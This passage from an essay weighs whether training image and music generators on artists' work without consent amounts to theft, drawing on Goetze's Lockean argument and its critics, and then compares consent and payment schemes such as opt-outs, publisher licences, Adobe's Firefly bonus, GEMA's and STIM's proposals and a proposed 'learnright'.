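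The society would also have to decide how to divide its income, and the tracing experiments are little help for ordinary pictures. Paying by the number of works would reward people for uploading more. Equal payments would give Jamal and Jimmy the same amount. A reasonable compromise might be to pay all members a general amount and pay an artist extra when a user names them in a prompt, since a name is much better evidence of what the user wanted than a resemblance found afterward.

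### Is training without consent theft?

In *Invasive Diffusion*, Hollie Mengert told Baio that someone was taking things she had learned since art school and using them to make art that she "didn't give permission for". Her complaint did not depend on how Ogbogu Kalu's model worked. Many artists call this kind of use theft. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025) rejects that charge, but first sets out the usual argument that companies used people's work without consent or payment, that the product competes with those people, and that nobody who published the work could have expected this.

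In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that developers steal artists' labor, a charge that would hold even if a model stored no pictures. Goetze rejects the literal comparison to an art heist because the artists still have their pictures. Models do sometimes plagiarize by copying, but too rarely for that to be the main complaint, and human beginners imitate styles too.

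The argument starts from the English philosopher John Locke's view that people own themselves and therefore their labor, and that when they mix this labor with materials nobody else owns, they own the result. Goetze suggests that for an artist, those materials include language, ideas and techniques. A developer who trains on the finished pictures without permission also works, but has no right to the materials, like someone who bakes a cake with grain stolen from a farmer.

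This reasoning might also make thieves of artists who study one another's pictures without asking, but Goetze sees two main differences. The first is consent. Artists who post their work know that other people will learn from it, and generally welcome this, but they had not agreed to its mass collection for training. Goetze compares them to people who gladly share news with friends on social media but never agreed to let the company use it to target advertisements. The second is fairness. Locke allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Training doesn't use pictures up, but generators work so fast and on such a scale that they can crowd artists out of paid work, while large companies collect the benefits. Goetze therefore thinks royalties alone would not fix the injustice, because artists would still lose the chance to earn a living from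 their craft.

The comparison with grain is weak, since a robbed farmer has less grain, while an artist whose pictures are used for training still has them all. Goetze answers that theft is using something without the consent of the person who has a claim to it. But a claim to a picture has never included control over every use. A critic can describe a painting against the painter's wishes, and a student can imitate it. To show that training is a use artists control, Goetze has to rely on the argument about what artists expected.

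Expectations also change. Someone who posts a drawing today probably knows a company may train on it. If expectations were all that mattered, companies could make the practice acceptable by continuing it until everyone was used to it. We need another reason why the old expectation deserved protection, and one may be that ignoring it had unfair results.

Unfair results are a separate wrong from theft. A model trained only on licensed and public-domain pictures could put just as many illustrators out of work. Power looms ruined many handloom weavers without anyone stealing their cloth. If the harm lies in lost livelihoods, the remedy might be taxes or income support, and it should help displaced workers whether or not a model trained on their work. Under the consent argument, building a model without permission would be wrong even if no artist lost a commission.

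*ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that copyright is the wrong tool because its past expansion has in many ways limited access to knowledge and culture. A right strong enough to stop every unwanted use of a picture would also restrict human artists, who depend on borrowing. A right limited to training would avoid this. It would not be arbitrary merely because machines and students do the same thing, since we often judge an act differently when machines do it in bulk. For example, a network of cameras that identifies everyone in the street is harmful, even though recognizing a neighbor there is not.

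In *AI Pirated my Art and Birthed Infringing Works*, the legal scholar Michael Murray lists "theft" among the metaphors that confuse copyright law. His objection doesn't defeat Goetze's argument, which is about ethics, not current law. But "theft" combines two complaints that need different answers. One is that developers used people's work without their consent, which many would have refused to give. That is wrong whatever we call it and whatever the weights contain. The other is the harm from competition, which is also real, but asking permission would not remove it.

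### Schemes for consent and payment

European Union law lets copyright holders opt out of commercial text and data mining. This gives artists some control but no money, and they have to object themselves. A model may still imitate an artist who opts out, because it can learn from other people's copies and imitations of the artist's work. The writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* all agreed that nobody should train on copyrighted creative work without consent and compensation, which an opt-out does not provide.

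Some publishers have asked authors for permission before licensing their books for AI training. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 for each book they agreed to license to an AI company for three years. The fee is for access to the text, like the price a reader pays for a copy, so it makes sense even if the model only learns from the book. Adobe instead trained Firefly, its image generator, on pictures that contributors had already supplied to its stock library. In 2023 it began paying a bonus to contributors whose images it had used, based on how many images they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. Adobe didn't have to trace Firefly's output to particular images, but some contributors complained that they had uploaded their pictures before Firefly existed and had no way to refuse.

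Music societies have gone further toward collective licensing. GEMA, which sued OpenAI over song lyrics, proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay 30 percent of their net income from generative music services. This would compensate songwriters as a group, without GEMA having to show which songs a model had stored. In 2025 the Swedish society STIM introduced a license that uses software to trace generated music back to the songs that influenced it. This approach assumes outputs depend on identifiable works, which is closer to the compressor description. If influence fades in music models as Dai and Gifford found it does in image models, the software may divide much of the money according to resemblance.

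Pasquale and colleagues propose a "learnright", a new legal right over the use of works for training. The name implies that models learn, and the right would put a price on learning when machines do it. With the separate add-ons that Murata and colleagues designed, a company could pay each artist according to measured dependence on their work, whether models learn style or compress art.

| Scheme | What determines payment | Description it presupposes |
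|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | No payment | Neither |
| License for access | A fee for each work | Neither, and it fits learning well |
| Stock-library bonus | Images supplied and their sales | Neither |
| Share of company income | Membership of a collecting society | Neither |
| Royalties by tracing | Estimated influence on each output | Closer to compression |
| Learnright | A license for training | Learning |
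| Separate add-ons | Measured dependence on each artist | Neither |

Most of these schemes work under either description, which suggests that the dispute over payment is less about how the models work than the slogans imply. The schemes differ more in whether they pay for works, influence or group membership.

Credit should be easiest to assign when a model is fine-tuned on one artist. Without Mengert's 32 pictures, Kalu's model would not have had her style, and he could have written to ask her. But some of those pictures were commissions for clients such as Disney, which may own the copyright. A scheme that pays copyright holders might therefore pay Disney for Mengert's style.
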